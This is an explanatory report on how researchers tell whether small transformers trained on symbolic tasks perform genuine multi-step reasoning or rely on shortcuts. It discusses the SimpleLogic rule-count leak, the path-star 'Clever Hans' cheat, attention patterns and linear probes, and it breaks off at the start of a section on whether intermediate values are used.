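# Multi-step reasoning or shortcuts in small transformers: how to tell which a trained network uses

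## What is multi-step reasoning in a small transformer, and what is a shortcut?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the standard architecture for large language models. Researchers also train much smaller transformers, with a few layers, on symbolic tasks, which are problems over arbitrary symbols with exact rules and a checkable answer. Examples include finding a path in a graph and working out a variable's value from a list of assignments. Many of these problems need several operations in a row, each using the result of the one before. A trained network often answers nearly all of them correctly, but correct answers don't show how it produced them. It may have carried out the operations, or it may have learned a pattern that correlates with the right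 answer and makes the operations unnecessary. Telling these cases apart is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that reverse-engineers the computations inside trained networks.

The answer to the problem "a=3, b=a+2, c=b+4, c?" is 9. A person would first find that b is 5 and then add 4. The 5, which does not appear in the question, is an intermediate result, a quantity that a correct procedure computes on the way to the answer.

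### The parts of a transformer

The network receives its input as tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In symbolic tasks one symbol is usually one token, so the example becomes "a", "=", "3", and so on. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in one of the small networks discussed below, 512 in another). This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$ it obeys

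$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP block. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run, from input to the prediction of a single next token, is a forward pass.

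Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can read from, with the weights summing to one, and adds in a weighted mix of the information there. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is determined separately from what it copies. A head can therefore select a position because the name "a" is stored there and copy the number 3 from it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each position separately. So a head has to move the 3 to the position that holds the 2, where an MLP block can most naturally combine them into a 5.

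Most language models also have a causal mask, which stops each position from reading later ones, so the order of the lines matters. In the example as written, the position of the 4 can hold the value of c because all the information needed comes before it. If the lines are reversed to "c=b+4, b=a+2, a=3, c?", the values of a and b are defined after the 4, so the model has to compute c at the few positions after the 3.

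### Why the number of layers limits the number of steps

One possible step-by-step solution of the example takes four layers. In layer 1, heads attach variable names to the numbers. The position of the 3 receives "a", and the position of the 2 receives "b" (the variable its line defines) and "a" (the variable its line uses). The 4 gets "c" and "b" in the same way, and the question mark gets "c". In layer 2, a head at the position of the 2 attends to the 3, which is labelled "a", and copies it, and the MLP block produces 5. In layer 3, a head at the position of the 4 copies that 5, and the MLP block produces 9. Layer 4 copies the 9 to the question mark, where the network makes its prediction. The step in layer 3 cannot happen earlier because the 5 is not in the residual stream until layer 2 writes it. Under this scheme, a further line, "d=c+1", would need a fifth layer.

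A transformer layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer problem adds parallel work but no sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one forward pass as a circuit that gets wider with longer inputs but never deeper, so information travels at most L steps through L layers. A network with L layers may still solve problems of more than L steps by merging several steps into one, but it can't keep adding a layer for each new step because its depth is fixed.

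A network can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. If it may produce "b=5" before it answers, the 5 becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Intermediate steps that a model writes as tokens before its answer are called a chain of thought. If the network has to produce the 9 directly after the question mark, any reasoning must take place in the activations, the numbers inside the network during a forward pass. This is usually called implicit reasoning, the term used in *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning.

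A network's output does not always show whether it used multi-step reasoning or a shortcut. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees. It outputs the path node by node from the root to a goal, which resembles a chain of thought. But at a fork, the correct next node depends on which branch leads to the goal, which may lie several levels further down. The network therefore has to do several steps of reasoning before it outputs that single token.

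### A rule that skips the step

A quicker way to get 9 from the example is to add up every number in the question (3+2+4) without using b. One head at the question mark could read all three numbers at once, and an MLP block could turn their average into their total, so a single layer might be enough.

If the second line becomes "b=7-a", then b is 4 and c is 8, but the sum of the numbers is 14. Subtracting any number that follows a minus sign fixes the rule for "b=a-2" but not for "b=7-a", where the minus sign comes before a variable. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained networks on chains of this kind with the lines in shuffled order. They traced characteristic errors to a rule that chains the numbers together and fails when a variable is being subtracted.

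Researchers call such rules shortcuts, but they use the word in two senses. A statistical shortcut relies on a correlation between surface features of the problem and the answer, and fails when the correlation changes. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) give a clear example in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*. Their network had to find the value of a variable in a 17-line program, and partway through training it mostly answered with the number on the first or second line. This gave 56% accuracy because the procedure that generated the programs tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top, but the rule fails when the answer is on a later line, such as line 12.

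A parallel shortcut computes the result of a sequential process in far fewer layers than the process has steps, and it may be exactly correct. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use "shortcut" in this sense in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Suppose a light starts off and the input is a list of instructions, each either "toggle" or "do nothing". The sequential method tracks the light through every instruction. The shortcut counts all the toggles at once and checks whether the count is odd, which means the light is on. A single transformer layer can do this and get the right answer every time.

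Whether adding up the numbers is a parallel or a statistical shortcut depends on the problems. If every line is an addition and affects the answer, the sum is always correct, and the rule is a parallel shortcut. If the problems can also include a line such as "b=7-a", or an irrelevant line such as "d=8", the rule is a statistical shortcut, and its accuracy depends on how often the generator produces problems where the sum is still correct.

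The two senses are easily confused in the literature. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, group them together when they describe models that "exploit spurious features or rely on parallelizable computations to bypass sequential execution". Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, define shortcuts as solutions that do not generalise, but cite Liu and colleagues, whose theoretical constructions are exact. The confusion is partly understandable, because the parallel solutions that Liu and colleagues obtained by training did generalise poorly to sequences of unseen length. But that is a finding about particular trained networks, and poor generalisation is not part of the definition of a parallel solution.

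### A working definition

In this report, a network does genuine multi-step reasoning if it computes intermediate results from the input and those results causally contribute to its answer, across the range of problems for which multi-step reasoning is claimed. Pan and colleagues similarly describe multi-step reasoning as drawing conclusions through a sequence of steps that build on one another. The definition used here adds the requirements about causal use and range.

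The causal demand is there because a network could compute b and then ignore it. Imagine that a 5 duly turns up at the position of the 2, while the answer comes from a head that adds up all the numbers. The 5 is then idle. Overwrite it with a 6 in the middle of the forward pass, leaving everything else alone, and the network will still answer 9. A network that relies on b will answer 10. (Probes and activation patching, the techniques for finding and replacing such values in practice, need a fuller treatment of their own.)

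Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a general account of what it takes to implement an algorithm on this idea. Philosophers had earlier proposed that a system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states in the right order. That standard proved too easy to meet, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that it had to be stricter. The causal version requires

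$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ a translation from the network's states into the algorithm's variables. In the example, $i$ overwrites the activations that represent b, $\omega(i)$ sets b to 6 in the three-line program, and both runs must end with c equal to 10. The match must hold for every intervention that the translation covers.

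The four-layer scheme above does genuine multi-step reasoning on chains of up to three assignments, but it cannot handle chains of ten. Any claim that the network does multi-step reasoning therefore needs to specify which problems it covers.

Under this definition, the intermediate results can differ from those a person would write down. For example, a network could first combine "+2" and "+4" into "+6" and then apply that to the 3. It would never compute b, but it would still compute and use an intermediate result. Some parallel shortcuts may therefore satisfy the definition, so "shortcut" is a slightly misleading name for them.

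The definition also doesn't refer to understanding or consciousness. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) objects that the field's usual definitions describe reasoning as a kind of thinking, which has unjustified connotations, and proposes the word "inference" instead. Defining reasoning in terms of computation avoids this problem. Højer also argues that a language model is a map from contexts to next-token probabilities, and that what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in this map. This argument is less persuasive as an answer to which method a network uses because, on problems made only of additions, a network that works out b and a network that adds up the numbers can implement exactly the same map through different internal computations.

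### Why small networks and symbolic tasks

When asked in which country the author of *Oliver Twist* was born, a commercial language model may go from the book to Dickens and from Dickens to England, or it may recall England because *Oliver Twist* and England appeared together thousands of times in its training data. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, point out that step-by-step inference and recall can both give the correct answer, and that the two are hard to tell apart when the training data are opaque. They therefore trained their networks from scratch on invented entities and relations, represented by arbitrary symbols, so that facts about the world could not help.

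A network can still memorise the training problems, so careful experimenters guard against this. Lin and colleagues removed from their test set any problem whose opening steps, beyond the first, matched those of a training problem, even if the variable names differed. They also did all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep each number small enough to be a single token.

A symbolic task also has a known correct algorithm, so a researcher can list in advance the intermediate results to look for. Researchers can easily generate data for the task and control what the data contain. Vompa and Tammet, whose networks judge whether a statement follows from given facts and if-then rules, generated 50,000 training problems for every combination of difficulty and correct answer, so that a network could not infer the answer from difficulty alone. Researchers can also inspect a small network completely. They can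 record or overwrite any activation in the path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues, which has one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Geiger and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where researchers have nowhere near as much access to a brain.

### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers usually test a trained network on new problems. The test is in-distribution if the same procedure generates the training and test problems, and out-of-distribution if a different procedure generates the test problems. Passing an in-distribution test is weak evidence against a statistical shortcut, because any correlation the network exploited in training also holds in the test problems.

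Test problems can differ from training problems in many ways. Lin and colleagues trained on chains of up to five steps and counted chains of six and seven as out-of-distribution. Vompa and Tammet also tested on longer problems, but they switched generators as well. Their training generator draws facts and rules at random and then computes what follows from them. Their test generator first fixes which statements are true and then builds rules to fit. The logic is the same in both, but the accidental patterns differ, so a network that relies on the patterns in its training data should do worse on the test problems.

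Each change exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what changed. Suppose a network is trained on short chains of additions and tested on longer ones. The shortcut of adding up the numbers still gives the right answer every time, while the four-layer network that works out b fails at six assignments because it runs out of layers. Ranking the two methods by this test alone would wrongly put the shortcut first.

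## How can a model answer correctly without taking the steps?

A network can learn a statistical shortcut only if some cue other than the required steps correlates with the right answer during training. In a chain of additions, the cue is easy to spot because the problem shows all the numbers to add. In other tasks, it can be as simple as the length of the problem. The training procedure can also reveal the answer. The standard examples are a 2022 experiment for cues in the problems and a 2024 experiment for cues from the training procedure. Researchers have since revised part of the diagnosis in both cases.

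### A logic task that a transformer can solve by construction

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson asked whether transformers can learn to reason over facts and rules written in simple English. High test scores on such tasks led to claims that they can. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested those claims more strictly with a set of problems they called SimpleLogic.

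A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts, rules and a query. The rules are definite clauses, which have the form

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n \rightarrow B,$$

meaning that B holds if all the conditions on the left hold. Suppose the facts are "happy" and "tall", and the rules are "happy → kind" and "kind and tall → brave". The query "brave" is true, because the first rule yields "kind" and the second then yields "brave". Here "kind" is an intermediate result. A query that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false. The example has depth 2, the number of steps in its shallowest proof. For false queries, depth measures how far a search has to go before every attempted proof fails.

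Each problem has 5 to 30 predicates, up to four rules per predicate, one to three conditions per rule, and a depth of 0 to 6. The predicates are adjectives from a list of 150, but their ordinary meanings and other outside knowledge don't help to solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018 without a causal mask, can do the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer does one step of forward chaining, applying every rule whose conditions already hold. The last layer also checks whether the query is among the results. This hand-built BERT solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

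### One set of problems, two samplers

A uniform sample of SimpleLogic problems would be useless for training because over 99.99% of them would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators, which Vompa and Tammet later reused. The rule-priority generator starts by choosing how many facts and rules to include and drawing them, while the label-priority generator starts by fixing which predicates are true. Both can produce any SimpleLogic problem and differ only in how often they produce each one, so a network that applies the rules should do equally well on both.

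The researchers trained BERT in the ordinary way on data from one sampler at a time, with 80,000 problems for each depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
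| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

At depth 6, the accuracy of the network trained on rule-priority problems falls from 95.5% on rule-priority problems to 57.3% on label-priority ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on a mixture of the two did not prevent such a drop. The resulting network scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of label-priority sampling that produces more alternative proofs.

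Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. That is clearly right for the full range of depths but less clear for shallow problems, because the network trained on rule-priority data stays above 99% on label-priority problems up to depth 2 and reaches 96% at depth 3. It could be applying rules for two or three steps and then guessing, but accuracy alone can't show whether it is. There is much less evidence that the network trained on label-priority data applies rules, since it gets only 66.9% of rule-priority problems right at depth 1.

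### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

Adding a rule to a problem can make a false query true, but it can never make a true query false. If "brave" follows from the facts, it still follows after someone adds "tall → sad". Logicians call this the monotonicity of entailment. So, other things being equal, a query is more likely to be true when the problem has more rules. In the rule-priority data, about half the queries are true when a problem has 38 rules, and 92.7% are true when it has 80, so a network could do well on the longer problems by counting the rules.

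This leak comes from logic itself, not from a mistake in the dataset's design, so it will appear in any collection of such problems that nobody has deliberately balanced. Its strength varies between samplers, and a rule tuned to one sampler will make errors on problems from another.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the rule count by building a balanced version of the rule-priority data. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed and discarded most of them, so that about half of the remaining queries were true for every rule count up to 80. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems. These problems come from the same sampler as the original ones, so the drop is good evidence that the network had been relying on the count. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems at depth 6,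 up from 57.3% for the original network.

The improvement was modest. The same network scored 94.4% on its own balanced problems, so most of the gap between samplers remained. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same pattern with lower scores, 50.0% before balancing and 57.2% after.

One could try to balance the other features too. The number of facts predicts the answer for the same reason as the number of rules. So does the average number of predicates per rule, which Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. But the cost grows quickly. If a share $p$ of the problems with a given feature value are true, and $p$ is above one half, balancing can keep at most a share $2(1-p)$ of them. Ending up with as much data as before then requires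 generating at least

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times the data. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true, and $k$ is about 5.5. Among those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are true, and $k$ is 20. Requiring 58 rules as well brings the share to 99.1% and $k$ to 55.6. These are minimum costs, each worked out for a single combination of values, and other combinations can be more lopsided. Nor does anyone have a complete list of features to balance.

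### What later work did about the leaks

Researchers can also weaken a correlation without discarding problems. *RobustLR* (2022), a similar dataset, includes negated statements, which let its creators control how many statements are true and false within each set of rules. Enström and colleagues kept the problems the same but trained BART, a transformer that generates text, to write out a whole proof before its verdict. This did not seem to remove the shortcut based on rule count. At depth 6, a BART trained on rule-priority data got 63.4% of label-priority problems right, compared with 71.6% for one trained on balanced data.

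Their other system was more than 99.8% accurate for every pairing of training and test sampler. In it, BART only names the next rule to apply, and a conventional program applies the rule, adds the conclusion to the facts and returns the updated problem to BART. The program keeps track of the intermediate results, and BART never has to compute more than one step at a time. This is a good way to build a reliable system, but the high accuracy is weak evidence that a transformer can do several steps within a forward pass.

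Vompa and Tammet tackled that harder version in 2026 with a less demanding way of balancing. They edit a problem just enough to flip its answer, for example by removing rules until the query no longer follows and then adding rules that don't change the answer to restore the count. A true problem with many rules is thus paired with a false one that has about as many. The correlation between rule count and answer is negative in the edited problems (−0.247, compared with 0.277 in the originals) and close to zero in the combined data (0.019).

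Balancing alone did not help their eight-layer networks answer label-priority problems of the depths seen in training. The average effect was −0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty of nearly 8. Balancing helped only when the networks also learned to write a chain of thought for the same problem, adding about 7 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends entirely on spurious correlations has nothing left to learn from once they are removed. Training on the written steps gives it something else to learn from, and that training alone added about 19 points.

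Even with these measures, an eight-layer network got only 62% of label-priority problems right at depth 6, compared with 95% of rule-priority ones. Networks of up to 128 layers closed the gap. On problems no deeper than those in training, their direct answers became about as reliable as those they gave after a chain of thought. So leaky features were probably only part of the trouble in 2022. A trained network may also need many more layers than a hand-built one to do the same job.

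### How training can give the answer away

SimpleLogic has one-word answers, but when the answer is a sequence, a network can use clues in the answer itself. Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token of the correct answer with the correct tokens before it as part of its input. Its own mistakes never become part of its input during training.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which this fails badly. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. For example, a graph might have two arms, 5→12→3→8 and 5→7→20→14. The input lists the six edges in random order, followed by the start (5) and the goal (14), and the correct output is the path from start to goal, "5, 7, 20, 14".

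The path is easy to find by working backward from the goal, 14. The only edge into 14 comes from 20, and the only edge into 20 comes from 7, which is next to the start, 5. Reversing the order of these nodes gives the path without any search. Working forward is harder because 5 has two outgoing edges and nothing nearby indicates which one to take.

Under teacher forcing, however, a network rarely needs either method. When it has to predict 20, the correct 7 is already in its input, so it can find the edge that begins with 7 and copy the other end. It can find 14 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues to stop. The cheat works for every node except the one after the start, where the network has to choose between 7 and 12. More training data doesn't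 remove the cheat, because every example includes the correct prefix.

A network can score well this way as long as it is given the correct prefix. On two-armed graphs with five-node paths, a network that uses the cheat and guesses the first step gets four nodes right every time and one node right half the time, or 90% of all nodes. When it has to generate the path from its own output, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

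Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in small transformers trained from scratch, in a pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape, so the failure is in-distribution. To confirm that the networks used the shortcut, they inserted a randomly chosen first node and checked whether the network continued along that node's arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, it did so 96% to 100% of the time.

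### Why the first choice stays unlearned

It is harder to explain why the network never learns the first step, since training penalizes its frequent errors there. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat removes the supervision the network would need. The later nodes of the path are the intermediate results of the backward method. If the network had to work them out from the goal, training on each node would help it learn part of that method. Because it can cheat, training on those nodes teaches it only to look up the next edge.

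That leaves only the first node as a target, and the network gets it right only if every backward step is right. If each of $l$ steps has $|C|$ candidate operations, the network has to find one working combination among $|C|^l$, and a combination with one wrong step gets no more credit than one with every step wrong. With ten candidates and four steps, there are 10,000 combinations. Under assumptions that rule out partial credit and helpful prior training, Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

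Three controls support this account. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large as percentages of correct paths, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of correct first nodes.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Reversed path | Teacherless training | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
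| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

In the reversed condition, the network outputs the path from goal to start. Each node is then one lookup away from the node before it, and accuracy is nearly perfect. Working backwards from the goal is a correct algorithm for the problem, although it uses almost the same operation as the cheat, which bypasses the problem by working forwards from a revealed node.

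Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the revealed nodes with dummy tokens, which makes the cheat impossible. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved several of the graphs, including the choice of the first node. It became accurate on the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards. The results of zero accuracy are less informative, because on most of the harder graphs the networks could not fit the training data. Of the two smaller networks, only the transformer solved any graph with this training, and it solved only the easiest one.

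In the last condition, the network has to predict only the first node. There are no later nodes to cheat on, yet it still does no better than chance. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and the cheat interferes only indirectly, by taking away the help that the rest of the path could have given.

### The dispute over the diagnosis

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the result as a warning about next-token prediction in general and speculated that it might apply to planning the plot of a story. They acknowledged that they had not tested very large models, that the task might have workarounds, and that the failure might not carry over to ordinary text.

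Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with two million training graphs and then looked for settings in which it disappears. Every run succeeded when the question came before the graph and whole arms were shuffled instead of single edges. These successes don't show that the networks followed the edges, because when each arm's edges are in order, a network can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, as Frydenlund later pointed out. Stronger evidence came from a transformer without a causal mask, which learned the fully shuffled task in almost every run, given enough layers and several different goals for each graph. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with a causal mask can represent a solution, though none in the experiments learned one from shuffled edges.

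*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), however, reports that networks with a causal mask did learn the task under teacher forcing and with next-token prediction. One successful change was to let the stated goal during training be any node on the arm, not just the last one, while still requiring the network to output the whole arm. The cheat remains available for all the later nodes. But the first choice requires no backward steps when the stated node is next to the start, one step when it is one node further out, and so on. The network learns parts of what it needs for the hardest questions from the easier ones. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, presumably for the same reason.

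Frydenlund concludes that the network needs training that breaks the task into smaller versions of itself, and that preventing the cheat is unnecessary. The original set-up hides these smaller tasks behind excess information, which Frydenlund calls adulterated supervision. In a further experiment, the network first had to write down each arm's first node together with its last. It learned which nodes were first and which were last (the last ones have only one edge) but usually failed to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Since pairing them requires only following edges and not choosing between arms, this suggests that the difficulty isn't planning either.

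These results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the path-star task. But even with the changed question, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded in the original set-up. The successes were all on small graphs, with at most five arms, and each method failed as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Both sides of the dispute find that the first node is hard to learn by itself, and attribute this to missing supervision for the steps in between. They disagree about how easily ordinary training data would supply that supervision.

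### What has been found since

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same basic failure, with standard training doing no better than guessing on graphs with five arms. Masked diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in varying orders, reached near-perfect accuracy on the same graphs in some runs and stopped improving in others, depending on whether they learned to fill in the answer backward.

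In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the standard architecture and training method but changed the training data. They copied a later stretch of the path into the training examples, just before the first choice. On five-node paths, this raised accuracy from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100% for graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms, respectively. On ten-node paths, accuracy stayed near chance unless the network first wrote out such a stretch itself, which raised accuracy to 91%.

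In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On two-armed graphs with five-node paths, networks that predicted one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while standard training stayed at 50% however much data they used. To find out why, they analysed a two-layer network on three-node paths, where the extra token is the goal. The network has to predict the goal before the middle node appears in its input. This trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads to it. Standard training doesn't give either layer a separate signal like this.

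Huang and colleagues also tested a binary tree, where the cheat cannot work because the tree branches at every node along the path, so the previous node never determines the next. Standard training improved on this graph with more data and larger networks, which fits the view that the cheat keeps it at chance on path-star graphs. But predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network, so the cheat explains only part of the difference between the two methods.

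## How can the algorithm be read out of a trained network?

Researchers often can't tell from a network's test answers how it reached them, so they also examine its computation. They can trace where information moves, check whether an intermediate result is present and whether the network uses it, and then test a hypothesis about the whole algorithm.

Three hypothetical networks make the methods easier to compare. All of them answer "a=3, b=a+2, c=b+4, c?" correctly, using arithmetic modulo 23 as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues. The step-by-step network is the four-layer scheme described earlier, which writes the 5 at the position of the 2 in layer 2 and the 9 at the position of the 4 in layer 3. The adding network reads all three numbers at the question mark in layer 1 and adds them there. The relay network also reads the 2 and the 4 directly at the question mark in layer 1, but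 the 3 takes the step-by-step route through the positions of the 2 and the 4 and reaches the question mark in layer 4. The network adds the three numbers only then, so it never computes b.

### Where does information move?

An attention head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the $W$s are matrices of learned weights, and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, which a researcher can print out for any input. In the step-by-step network, the position of the 2 attends to the 3 in layer 2, the position of the 4 attends to the position of the 2 in layer 3, and the question mark attends to the position of the 4 in layer 4. In the adding network, the question mark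 gives each number a third of its attention in layer 1.

An attention pattern describes one input, but the weights determine what a head does on every input. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ controls where the head reads, and the output-value product $W_O W_V$ controls what it copies. Elhage and colleagues combine each product with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, which gives two tables with a row and a column for every token. One shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the prediction. Each table has 2.5 billion entries for a language model with 50,000 tokens, but only 2,500 for a symbolic task with 50 tokens.

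In the adding network, the first table would show high scores for the question mark paired with any number. The step-by-step network is harder to read this way because its layer-2 head matches on a variable name that layer 1 has written. A researcher therefore has to trace the weights of both layers together. Reading each head's weights separately can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

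The attention pattern alone doesn't show whether a network is the step-by-step or the relay one, because in both, a layer-3 head at the position of the 4 attends to the position of the 2. By then that position holds several pieces of information, including the 2 itself. The pattern doesn't show whether the head copies a 5 or a 3, or whether the copied information affects the answer.

Researchers can test whether a route matters by blocking the others. Lin and colleagues let each token attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens before it. In the running example, the 3 comes six tokens before the 2, which comes six tokens before the 4. If each position can attend only six tokens back, the step-by-step network still works. The other two networks fail because the question mark is nine tokens after the 2. Success under this restriction is better evidence than failure, because a network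 that wasn't trained with it may fail for unrelated reasons.

### Is the value of b present?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. To look for b, a researcher runs the network on thousands of problems, saves the vector $x$ at the position of the 2 after a given layer, and labels each vector with the true value of b. The probe scores every possible value $k$ and picks the highest:

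$$\hat{b} = \arg\max_k \left(w_k^\top x + \beta_k\right).$$

Training adjusts only $w_k$ and $\beta_k$ and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new problems.

In the step-by-step network, a probe after layer 1 should do no better than guessing (1 in 23, or about 4%), and a probe after layer 2 should be almost perfect. In the adding network, accuracy should stay at about 4% in every layer, because no information about a reaches the position of the 2. The comparison between layers matters as much as the final score, and Brinkmann and colleagues made such a comparison when they probed for a tree's edges before and after the layer they thought wrote those edges.

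A probe can also do part of the work itself. After layer 2, the relay network has both the 3 and the 2 at the probed position but hasn't added them. With ordinary arithmetic, a linear probe could do the addition. If $d$ is the number added to a, the probe can give each value $k$ the score

$$k(a+d) - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2,$$

which is highest when $k = a+d$. It would then report a 5 that the network never computed. Arithmetic modulo 23 makes this harder. The trick still works when the sum is below 23, which covers 276 of the 529 possible pairs, but no linear probe can get every pair right if the vector stores the two numbers separately. Averaged over all pairs, such a probe gives the right answer the same score as the right answer plus one, so the right answer can't always win. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be weak evidence that b is present, while 100% would be strong evidence.

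Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check on how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as

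$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points and 31.4 points).

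A similar control for b would give each of the 529 pairs of numbers a random label. A probe that does well on b and badly on the random labels is not just memorising pairs. But it could still be adding the numbers itself, since addition follows a simple rule and the random labels don't.

Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive about whether the probe relied on spurious features.

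In multi-step problems, a probe's predictions may also depend on where in the chain a vector comes from. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a given vector into another run will succeed. Insertion succeeds more often with vectors from early in the chain, so the paper controls for position by shuffling the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, so they used more than position. The average margin was 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

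Even a perfect, selective probe shows only that b is present, not that the network uses it.

### Is the value used?

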